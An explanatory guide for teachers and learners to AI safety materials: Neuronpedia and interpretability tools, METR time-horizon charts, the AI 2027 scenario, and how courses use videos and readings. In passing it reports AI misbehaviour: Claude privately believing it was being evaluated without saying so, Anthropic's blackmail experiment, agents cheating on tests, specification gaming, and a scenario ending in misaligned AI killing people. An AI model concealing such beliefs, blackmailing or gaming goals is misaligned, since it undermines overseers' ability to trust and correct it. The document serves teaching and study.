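Suppose an activation is two numbers, (3, 4), and *λ* is 1. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a score of 7. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can also rebuild it perfectly, with a strength of 5 and a score of 5, so training favours the single feature if this pattern is common. Reducing the strength to 4.5 lowers the score to 4.75, because it adds an error of 0.25 but cuts the penalty by 0.5. This is one reason reconstructions are never quite exact. Some newer autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

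Neuronpedia gives each feature its own page, which shows the texts that activated the feature most, how often it is active, and which tokens it makes more or less likely to come next. For one autoencoder with 24,576 features, Neuronpedia took the examples from about three million tokens of web text, so a rare use of a feature may not appear.

The label at the top usually comes from another language model. For many features, Neuronpedia showed GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the top examples and asked what the feature was about. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a newer method that also gives the labelling model the tokens that the feature promotes. Lin found that this helped with features whose function is to produce a particular next word. Labels can be very broad. According to Neuronpedia, gpt-4o-mini labelled one feature in Llama 3.1 "concepts related to the interpretation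 and understanding of machine learning models".

### An exercise with one feature

One feature on the site promotes the tokens "clean" and "liness", the end of "cleanliness". A student could investigate a feature like this in five steps:

1. Search for it, either by typing "cleaning" to search the labels or by entering a sentence to see which features it activates most. The second way is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone's label.
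2. Read the examples before the label, including the weaker ones, and look for what they have in common.
3. Write a label specific enough to be wrong. "The removal of dirt" is better than "cleaning-related concepts".
4. Predict what the feature will do on new sentences, then try them. "She scrubbed the kitchen floor" is about dirt but doesn't contain the word, and "He has a clean driving record" is the reverse. If only the second activates the feature, it probably tracks the word.
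5. Strengthen the feature with the steering tool, which adds its direction to the model's activations as the model writes. Keep the prompt, temperature and random seed the same, and compare the result with the ordinary output.

Only the last step tests whether the feature affects what the model writes. If nothing changes, the label may still be right, because a model can represent a topic without using it in its next few words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether strengthening it will change behaviour. Stanford's AxBench comparison, whose data Neuronpedia hosts, found that even simple methods steer models better than sparse autoencoders do.

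### Following an answer through the model

An attribution graph, such as the one for the Dallas question, shows which features led to the answer for one text, while a feature page covers one feature across many texts. To make a graph, researchers substitute transcoders into the model. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones. For example, if a "Texas" feature has a strength of 6 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5 (invented numbers), the "Texas" feature contributes 3 to the "say Austin" feature. The software removes the weak links, and a person usually groups similar features and names the groups.

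Besides the path through "Texas", Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut in the Dallas graph from "Dallas" straight to "Austin", which popular accounts of the example tend to leave out. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, but students can make a graph for the same question with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. According to Neuronpedia's announcement, students have also been able to change features within the graph since August 2025, so they can try the swap from Texas to California themselves.

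Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. The original graphs show that attention moved information from one word to another, but not why. A team at Fudan University in China has since added features for attention, and Neuronpedia now offers these fuller graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

### Where the site came from and what it covers

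Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the individual neurons of GPT-2 Small. It soon became a game with pixel art and an item shop, in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. He closed the game in early 2024 to focus on tools for researchers, and made the code and data public in March 2025, so anyone can now run a copy.

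By autumn 2026, Neuronpedia had more than five terabytes of data and over 50 million searchable features and similar items. Its models range from GPT-2 Small to recent ones such as Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The site only covers models with public weights, so students can't use it to look inside Claude or ChatGPT.

No count of Neuronpedia's users seems to be public. Teachers can easily set exercises on it because every feature page has its own link, and they can collect pages into a list or embed them in their own site. It isn't clear how many courses do this. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page on the same subject, covers older methods for image models. One method is to adjust an image until it strongly activates a neuron. OpenAI Microscope, another browser tool, used this method to produce images for every neuron in several networks.

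Five of the nine releases that Neuronpedia features come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic is one of the site's funders. The methods are important, but a beginner who starts from the front page will mostly learn one company's approach.

The methods also change quickly. The Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through a text, was added to the site in July 2026. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, because noisy data had been corrupting the original's averages.

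### How a student can be misled

A label can fit a neuron's strongest examples and miss the rest. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that mostly concerns Colorado but has a rare second use for tornadoes. Someone who read only the top examples would label it "Colorado" and miss the second use.

A label can also leave out what a neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that makes the model more likely to write "John", whether the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about the Gospel writer. The automatic description doesn't mention John because the labelling model was given what activated the neuron, but not what the neuron contributed. Step 4 of the exercise would not reveal the omission, but the list of promoted tokens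 might.

Researchers can score labels by how well they predict activity on new text, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five ways to do so. The scores depend heavily on how hard the test is. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, and a second model could then tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Using random text makes the test easier, since a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. In their other, more convincing test, a model given only the descriptions wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

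Even a sensible-looking label doesn't show that the model learned anything. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had deliberately not corrected for running thousands of tests at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Researchers should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and check that the results are clearly worse.

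The examples on Neuronpedia's front page can mislead students, because the Dallas graph and the feature about cats are both unusually easy to understand. A student would get a much better idea of how clear features usually are by opening ten with the site's random feature button and trying to label them.

Features depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. Researchers choose the number of features and the size of *λ*, and training starts from random numbers, so two autoencoders for the same model can divide up its activity differently. In an autoencoder with more features, a "cars" feature may split into several for different kinds of car. Neuronpedia has several autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, including a set made to study this splitting, so students can look for the same concept in two of them. If it appears in only one, they should be cautious about saying that the model "has" that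 feature.

Some newer tools replace the short label with whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, then checked these findings with other methods. Training rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. A fluent sentence is also more persuasive than a three-word label, and a student who reads one on Neuronpedia usually hasn't checked it with other methods.

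### Are single neurons readable after all?

Lessons usually introduce sparse autoencoders by explaining that single neurons are too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the standard argument that many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Researchers then need an autoencoder to separate the concepts.

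This argument became much weaker during 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and used neurons to trace how a model gets from a city to its state's capital. In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find an early circuit that convinced many researchers of superposition because a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, and that most of the confusing neurons in the same image model, InceptionV1, came from flaws in its design. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements, with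 the same size and training data.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with a different job on each side counts as two poles with one job each. The figure also depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one idea with new branches, but a stricter judge might count two. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and 90% is best read as a rough estimate.

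In November, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reached a compatible result on a narrower question, which was what a neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, the neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron responds to both hacking tools and Gospels, but adds the same name to the output each time.

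The strongest challenge so far is the number of neurons a model needs. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At 30 seconds a label, reading the neurons behind a single token in the largest model would take more than a year of full-time work, so a model can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. These counts don't show whether each neuron has one job, and inneratom-ai's study of the 90% claim is still to come.

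Users also have to choose which texts to test. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work and notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that has one clear function in ordinary web text may do something else in those situations.

Teachers can keep using sparse autoencoders, but they should stop presenting superposition as the settled reason for them. The cat-and-car neuron is still a good example of a puzzling observation, as long as students hear both explanations. A first exercise could now use a single neuron, which is part of the model itself, so students wouldn't have to consider how someone trained an autoencoder. Neuronpedia made this possible on 9 November 2026, when it announced in *The Residual Stream* that it was adding 8.6 million neurons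 and 1.3 million explanations from the research community, a return to its original subject.

Students can then compare the two approaches on a practical task. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons might therefore be a good place to start when trying to understand one answer, but a trained classifier is still the better choice for reliably filtering harmful text.

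## Interactive data charts and scenario websites

Neuronpedia and similar tools let a student examine one model, but they can't show how fast models are improving or where that might lead. Learners mostly turn to data charts for the first and scenario websites for the second. Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer, called METR's chart of time horizons "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

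### How a point gets onto a chart

Some points on these charts are estimates, because companies often don't publish figures such as how much computation they used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, keeps public databases of models, data centres and chip sales. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends in many subjects, uses Epoch's figures for several of its AI charts. A dot looks the same whether a company published the number or a researcher inferred it, so it's worth reading the notes under the chart.

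METR's points come from tests, mostly of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The process, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

1. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
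2. A model attempts each task about six times. Reviewers check for cheating, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*: *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). The fit supplies *h* and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR plots it against the model's release date.

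If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the model should pass 80% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though many readers think it means that the AI works alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less than two hours. "Half the time" is an average across tasks, and an AI's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

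### What the uncertainty range covers

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's software calculates such a range by drawing groups of related tasks at random from the real set, with repeats allowed, then drawing tasks from those groups and the model's attempts at those tasks. It refits the curve to the sample and repeats the process many times. The range covers the middle 95% of the answers and shows how much the result depends on the tasks METR happened to have.

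The range doesn't account for errors in the task lengths or for the choice of curve. In January 2026, METR (2026) had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a March note on its modelling, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This better record lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its halfway point towards longer tasks. Dropping the tasks published online lowered the horizon to about 7 hours.

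METR's estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimate of any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If every task really takes 40% longer than METR thinks, every horizon rises by 40% but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if the errors grew with task length, which could happen if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

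### What a logarithmic axis does

Each extra hour takes up the same height on a linear axis, while each doubling does on a logarithmic axis, so steady exponential growth makes a straight line on the latter. On an axis from one minute to 27 hours, a model with a one-hour horizon would sit less than 4% of the way up the linear version and about 55% of the way up the logarithmic one. People looking at the linear chart may think that almost nothing happened until last year, while those looking at the logarithmic chart may think that progress is calm and orderly. The axis also changes how lopsided the uncertainty looks. For Opus 4.6, the part of the range above 12 hours is eight times as long as the part below on a linear axis, but only about twice as long on a logarithmic one.

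Many people misread logarithmic charts. In a 2020 experiment, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed Americans the same Covid-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. About 84% of those who saw the linear chart answered a basic question about it correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic chart. Several sites let users switch between the two scales, and a teacher can ask students to describe the trend before and after switching.

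Equal steps along either axis do not represent equal gains in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts AI charts with a thermometer, on which each degree always means the same amount of extra heat. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, but the doubling was in the length of the tasks, and nobody has a scale that can show a model is twice as good.

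The kind of task also matters, so a learner can believe the chart and still doubt that it describes most office jobs. Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies can easily train on them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart were closer to the data than AI 2027 was, but at an 80% success rate they still gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

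### From one hour to 27

When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. That is a roughly 27-fold increase, or about 4.75 doublings in 20 months. This works out to one doubling every 4.2 months, compared with METR's own figure of 3.6 months.

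The gap has several likely causes. The calculation uses two models, while METR fits a trend through many, and the result depends on where the trend starts. In METR's January 2026 data, horizons doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The last data point is also uncertain. If its true value were 54 hours, the calculation would give 3.5 months.

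The two estimates also come from different tasks. The 27-hour estimate uses a new, harder set, and the one-hour estimate uses an old one. If the March 2025 model had a horizon of 34 minutes on the new tasks, the calculation would give exactly 3.6 months. An earlier change of tasks had a similar effect. In January 2026, METR's estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

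An explainer from 2025 probably gives the doubling time as seven months. Starting from one hour in March 2025, viewers who trust that figure would expect about 7 hours in November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR found. For November 2027 they would expect about 24 hours, while the newer rate gives about 270, or almost seven working weeks. The course page *AI Doubling Rate* projects 10 hours for June 2026, which Opus 4.6 had passed by February, and 20 hours for January 2027, which models have already passed. A quiz in another copy of the page still marks "every 7 months" as correct. That answer is correct as an average from 2019 to early 2025, so the teacher only has to add those dates to the question.

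Professionals also find it hard to keep up. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by 5 March she thought that was much too conservative. Her original prediction now looks quite good, though the tasks have changed since. METR warned in May that its old tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Replacing them is expensive, since having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

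### Seeing what a number means

AI Digest, a website from the nonprofit Sage, tries to make such trends concrete. One interactive page lets readers judge the improvement themselves by comparing how successive models respond to the same request. In its AI Village, which opened in spring 2025, several agents get their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal, and anyone can watch. The first group raised about $2,000 for charity, though it made many mistakes along the way.

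Demonstrations of AI agents show learners how a capable model gets stuck on a web form or loses track of a plan, which METR's chart leaves out. But a few demonstrations can't show how often a model succeeds, and a clip of an old agent failing is a poor guide to current ones. The chart and the demonstrations work best together, with the model's name and date beside each.

### How AI 2027 was built

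Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience of working at OpenAI. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and did it again. The first ending they finished became the "race" ending, in which competition with China keeps development going and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. They wrote the "slowdown" ending afterwards, from roughly the same premises, to show a more hopeful outcome. They didn't choose the two endings for being equally likely, though readers who see two buttons at the fork may assume they are.

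CFG, a European think tank, first listed 25 factors that might shape AI's future, then used the list to develop several contrasting scenarios. Such a set is better than one long story for showing the range of possible futures, but worse for showing how each event might cause the next.

In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note that 2027 had been the most likely year in its forecast, not the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 22% to 2027, 18% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

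### When the formula decides the date

The AI Futures Project also has a forecasting model on the web. According to *AI Futures Model* (2026), a summary of the December 2025 update, many of the settings are judgement calls, and readers can change them and see how the forecast changes. This is a good way to learn which assumptions matter, although the sliders only change numbers in a formula that someone else chose.

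In June 2025 the blogger titotal made this criticism of the original AI 2027 forecasting model, part of which assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would be quicker than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.2 months and each later one takes 10% less time. However many doublings there are, the total can't exceed

4.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 42 months

| Target, starting from one hour | Every doubling takes 4.2 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
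|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 46 months | 29 months |
| A million working years | 130 months | 40 months |

With the second formula, making the target a million times harder adds less than a year, so two people could disagree strongly about what AI must be able to do and still get nearly the same date.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms but defended the general shape of the curve. The argument is that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them would have no finite time horizon, and steady doubling would never get there. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but not by a particular year. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve heading for infinity. Growth has since become faster, as the authors expected, but a one-off gain from training on tasks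 that software can check would look similar so far.

Lifland and colleagues now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up programmers, which avoids the problem of infinite horizons. They estimate how quickly the speed-up minus one is doubling (it doubles when the speed-up goes from 1.5 times to 2) and extend the trend, but they still have to assume a shape for the curve.

### The revisions

The authors' successive forecasts are not all for the same milestone:

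| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Take-off most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would keep over its human programmers: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same milestone: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo gives even odds of AI replacing the best human researchers before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update expect AI to be able to replace those researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

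The November change followed METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without it. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues ran the model with many settings and kept only the runs that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for AI replacing the best researchers. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

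This method makes good use of surprising evidence, but it keeps the formula that failed to predict it. The simpler methods agree fairly well, though several rely on Anthropic's own figures or staff reports, so they could all be wrong together. The paper calls its explanations for the model's failure highly preliminary.

Checking a forecast against events also takes judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo got their original figure of about 65% of the scenario's pace by averaging their predictions by category. Averaging the predictions individually gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower figure and explained why, so readers can decide whether they agree with the choice.

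### What vivid stories and charts do to judgement

Psychologists have known for decades that a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked a second group to estimate the chance that this would happen along with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

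Merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In a study of the 1976 US election, John Carroll found that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Philip Tetlock later found that experts who worked through detailed political scenarios could give the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. No comparable experiment on readers of AI 2027 seems to exist. A simple one would give half the participants the story and the other half a plain list of its claims, then ask both groups to estimate the probabilities of the same events.

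There is less evidence on interactive charts. Kim, Reinecke and Hullman found in 2017 that people remembered data better if they had first drawn what they expected to see. That is a good reason to hide the end of the line on METR's chart and ask a class to draw the rest. But someone who remembers a straight line perfectly may still extend it too confidently when forecasting.

### Using a scenario in a lesson

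A teacher can use AI 2027 without presenting it as a prediction. It helps to begin before anyone opens the site.

1. Students write down how likely they think it is, year by year, that an AI company will replace its best researchers with AI. They keep the paper.
2. They read as far as the fork and label ten claims as measured, extrapolated or assumed. Arguments about the labels are useful, because many claims turn out to be mixtures.
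3. In pairs, they change one assumption and write what happens next. One pair might halve the speed of progress, and another might have a government step in a year earlier.
4. They read both endings and list what would have to be true for each. The teacher shouldn't ask for a vote on which is likelier, because that suggests there are only two possibilities.
5. They write their probabilities again. Anyone whose number has moved has to name the evidence that moved it, and a frightening scene doesn't count.

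The class can then look up the authors' latest forecast, write its date beside their own, and choose one claim they could check before the end of term.

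## How courses, fellowships and self-taught students use these materials

Unlike YouTube, courses give students a set order for the material, other students to argue with, and someone who may notice when an explanation hasn't worked. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course has six units. In each, participants read and write for two to three hours, then meet about eight others and an expert facilitator on Zoom for two hours. The nonprofit charges nothing and has taught more than 10,000 people since 2022.

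Other groups also teach from BlueDot's reading lists. In Toronto, TAISI (2025) ran a fellowship (in this field, a part-time reading group) whose curriculum was "(almost) a copy" of one of BlueDot's. *I made an AI safety fellowship. What I wish I knew* describes eight weeks of classes in Christchurch, New Zealand, which used BlueDot's material and had about nine people a week. So when BlueDot's staff pick a video, they are also influencing what is taught in courses they don't run.

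### Four uses

Videos often teach students the vocabulary they need before they read a paper. MAIA's *Week 0*, the optional start of a fellowship run by MIT's student safety group, consists mainly of six video chapters on neural networks by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. They take about two hours, and the organisers consider them "fully sufficient" for learning how training works and how a transformer is built.

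Policy students get much less. The student groups AISST (2025) at Harvard and BASIS at Berkeley assign only the first 12.5 minutes of the first chapter, in week 1. That chapter explains what a network is made of, and the next one covers training. A student who stops there hasn't seen why nobody writes a model's behaviour by hand, which is arguably what a future regulator most needs to know. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* for beginners is better in this respect because its main list includes a short overview of language models, and it offers the chapters on networks and training as optional extras.

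A video can also replace the reading. In MAIA's *Week 3*, on inner alignment, Robert Miles's 2021 video on mesa-optimisers is a core item. The CoinRun paper is in the third tier, "further readings", and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the paper Miles explains, isn't on the list, so most of these students will know the theory only through Miles. The choice is reasonable for MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), which sets no work outside its weekly meetings, but the session leader needs to have read the original paper.

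Different courses can use the same video in different ways. Rational Animations made a film about what researchers found inside an image-recognition network. It is on the main list in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, "Understanding AI", along with an essay that calls the search for such explanations misguided, so students have an argument to discuss. In another BlueDot course's unit on how AI systems "think", the film is optional and students get closer to the evidence by reading "Zoom In", one of the original articles on that network.

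Some teachers use videos mainly to start a discussion. In *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI*, Wang (2025) had graduate students at UC San Diego discuss AI safety videos in the first class, before teaching them how language models work. The students then built a neural network from scratch by describing what they wanted to an AI coding tool. Five weeks later, in a class on existential threats, Wang asked for their opinions again, now that they knew how the technology worked. Any teacher could copy this, and it would work even better if students wrote down their first opinions and kept them.

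*CC* (Reilly, 2026), a session plan for a university course on AI policy, requires students to finish anything marked "watch" or "listen" before class and to post a discussion question. The question takes a minute to write and gives the teacher some idea of who has watched or listened.

The remaining use is as a laboratory, where students change something and see what happens, but this is mostly optional. The practical half of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* has its own exercises and makes ARENA's chapter on transformers optional. ARENA teaches technical safety work through programming exercises, so the chapter is a big commitment for an extra. *CS 2881R*, Barak's (2025) Harvard course, listed an interactive simulation of an AI take-off under the class on AI systems improving themselves, but marked only the papers and talks above it as pre-reading. The course did include laboratory work, with a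 group of students running a small experiment for most lectures.

These lists include far fewer wiki pages than videos. LessWrong did, however, set up a wiki page to collect the notes from Barak's course.

### Is the SB 1047 film required at Berkeley?

Michaël Trazzi made a 30-minute documentary about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Singh (June 2026) wrote in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* that the film was "now a required resource in a UC Berkeley policy course".

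No public syllabus seems to confirm this requirement. Singh mentions it without naming the course or its teacher, in a list of successes of a fellowship for video makers that Singh co-founded and Trazzi attended. The claim may well be true. *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary* (Trazzi, 2025) follows the bill from committee to committee and discusses why AI companies supported or opposed it, which is useful material for a policy class. But without the syllabus we can't tell whether students write about the film, argue with it or just watch it, so it's safer to describe the requirement as reported.

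### Which materials machine-learning researchers liked

People who already worry about AI usually choose these materials, and they may be poor judges of what works on anyone else. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a small pilot that tested this. About 28 researchers, invited at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences, read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each on a seven-point scale for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

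Blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers and an article by Sam Bowman, another machine-learning researcher. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard ranked seventh, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI ranked last. Gates, Burns and many people in their community admired both. Participants commonly complained that the material was too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fear, or lacked empirical evidence.

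BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* on the technical challenge includes Cotra's essay in its main list, next to a Rational Animations video on specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its designers didn't want). That choice may be reasonable, because people who apply for a safety course differ from researchers who answer a survey. But this difference suggests that a teacher shouldn't give BlueDot's list unchanged to sceptical engineers.

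The pilot can't support much more than that:

- The top two places are too close to call. Steinhardt's posts averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and a reader calculated that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 29% of the time. (That sum treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. The same people gave both, so a paired test would have been better.)
- Everyone got the materials in the same order, so an early piece may have affected the ratings of later ones.
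- The authors' names were visible. A researcher may call an argument "insightful" from a respected colleague and "speculative" from a stranger. Participants also probably knew that Gates, who was running the survey, had given one of the talks.
- Liking isn't persuasion. As one commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out, Steinhardt barely mentions alignment in the posts, so readers could enjoy them and carry on exactly as before.

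The pilot also can't show whether video works better than text, since participants could choose a transcript where one was available. The two long talks ranked second and last, so format didn't determine the ranking.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) repeats the result straight after describing Gates's interviews with about 100 experts, which makes the sample sound bigger than it was. The result is also old. In 2022 it was fair to ask for empirical evidence, and little existed. Teachers can now assign Anthropic's blackmail experiment or OpenAI's published cases of agents misbehaving, and someone should repeat the survey with those included. It would help to ask participants what they believed before and after.

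### What goes wrong in class

Dated examples are the easiest problem to fix. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Prioritisation* requires students to watch a 45-minute talk from 2024, then spend 15 minutes on what has changed since and which advice is timeless. This turns an old video into an exercise with no extra work for the teacher. BlueDot Impact instead updates the course, and the outline of its *AGI Strategy* now includes a part on the Hugging Face incident. Groups that copied an earlier list don't get such changes unless they check for them. The AISST and BASIS lists from 2025 both include a 2023 article on four charts of AI progress.

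One-sided selection is harder to see from inside a course. Barak, who works part-time at OpenAI, wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that OpenAI speakers were easier to get, though guests also came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several nonprofits. Rinberg, in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, reports that students liked the guest lectures but wanted more time to question the speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. Only 21 of 69 students answered that questionnaire, and ChatGPT summarised the replies, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that inviting varied speakers isn't enough if students have no time to challenge them.

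A newer platform, Lens Academy, has instead built an introductory course around one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Reflections on Lens Academy*, written by a participant, reports that using a single book made the discussions deeper, which is plausible. But the book's title is a flat prediction, and the course's founder says in a comment that the book makes a "relatively compelling case", which is a reason to pair it with a good critic.

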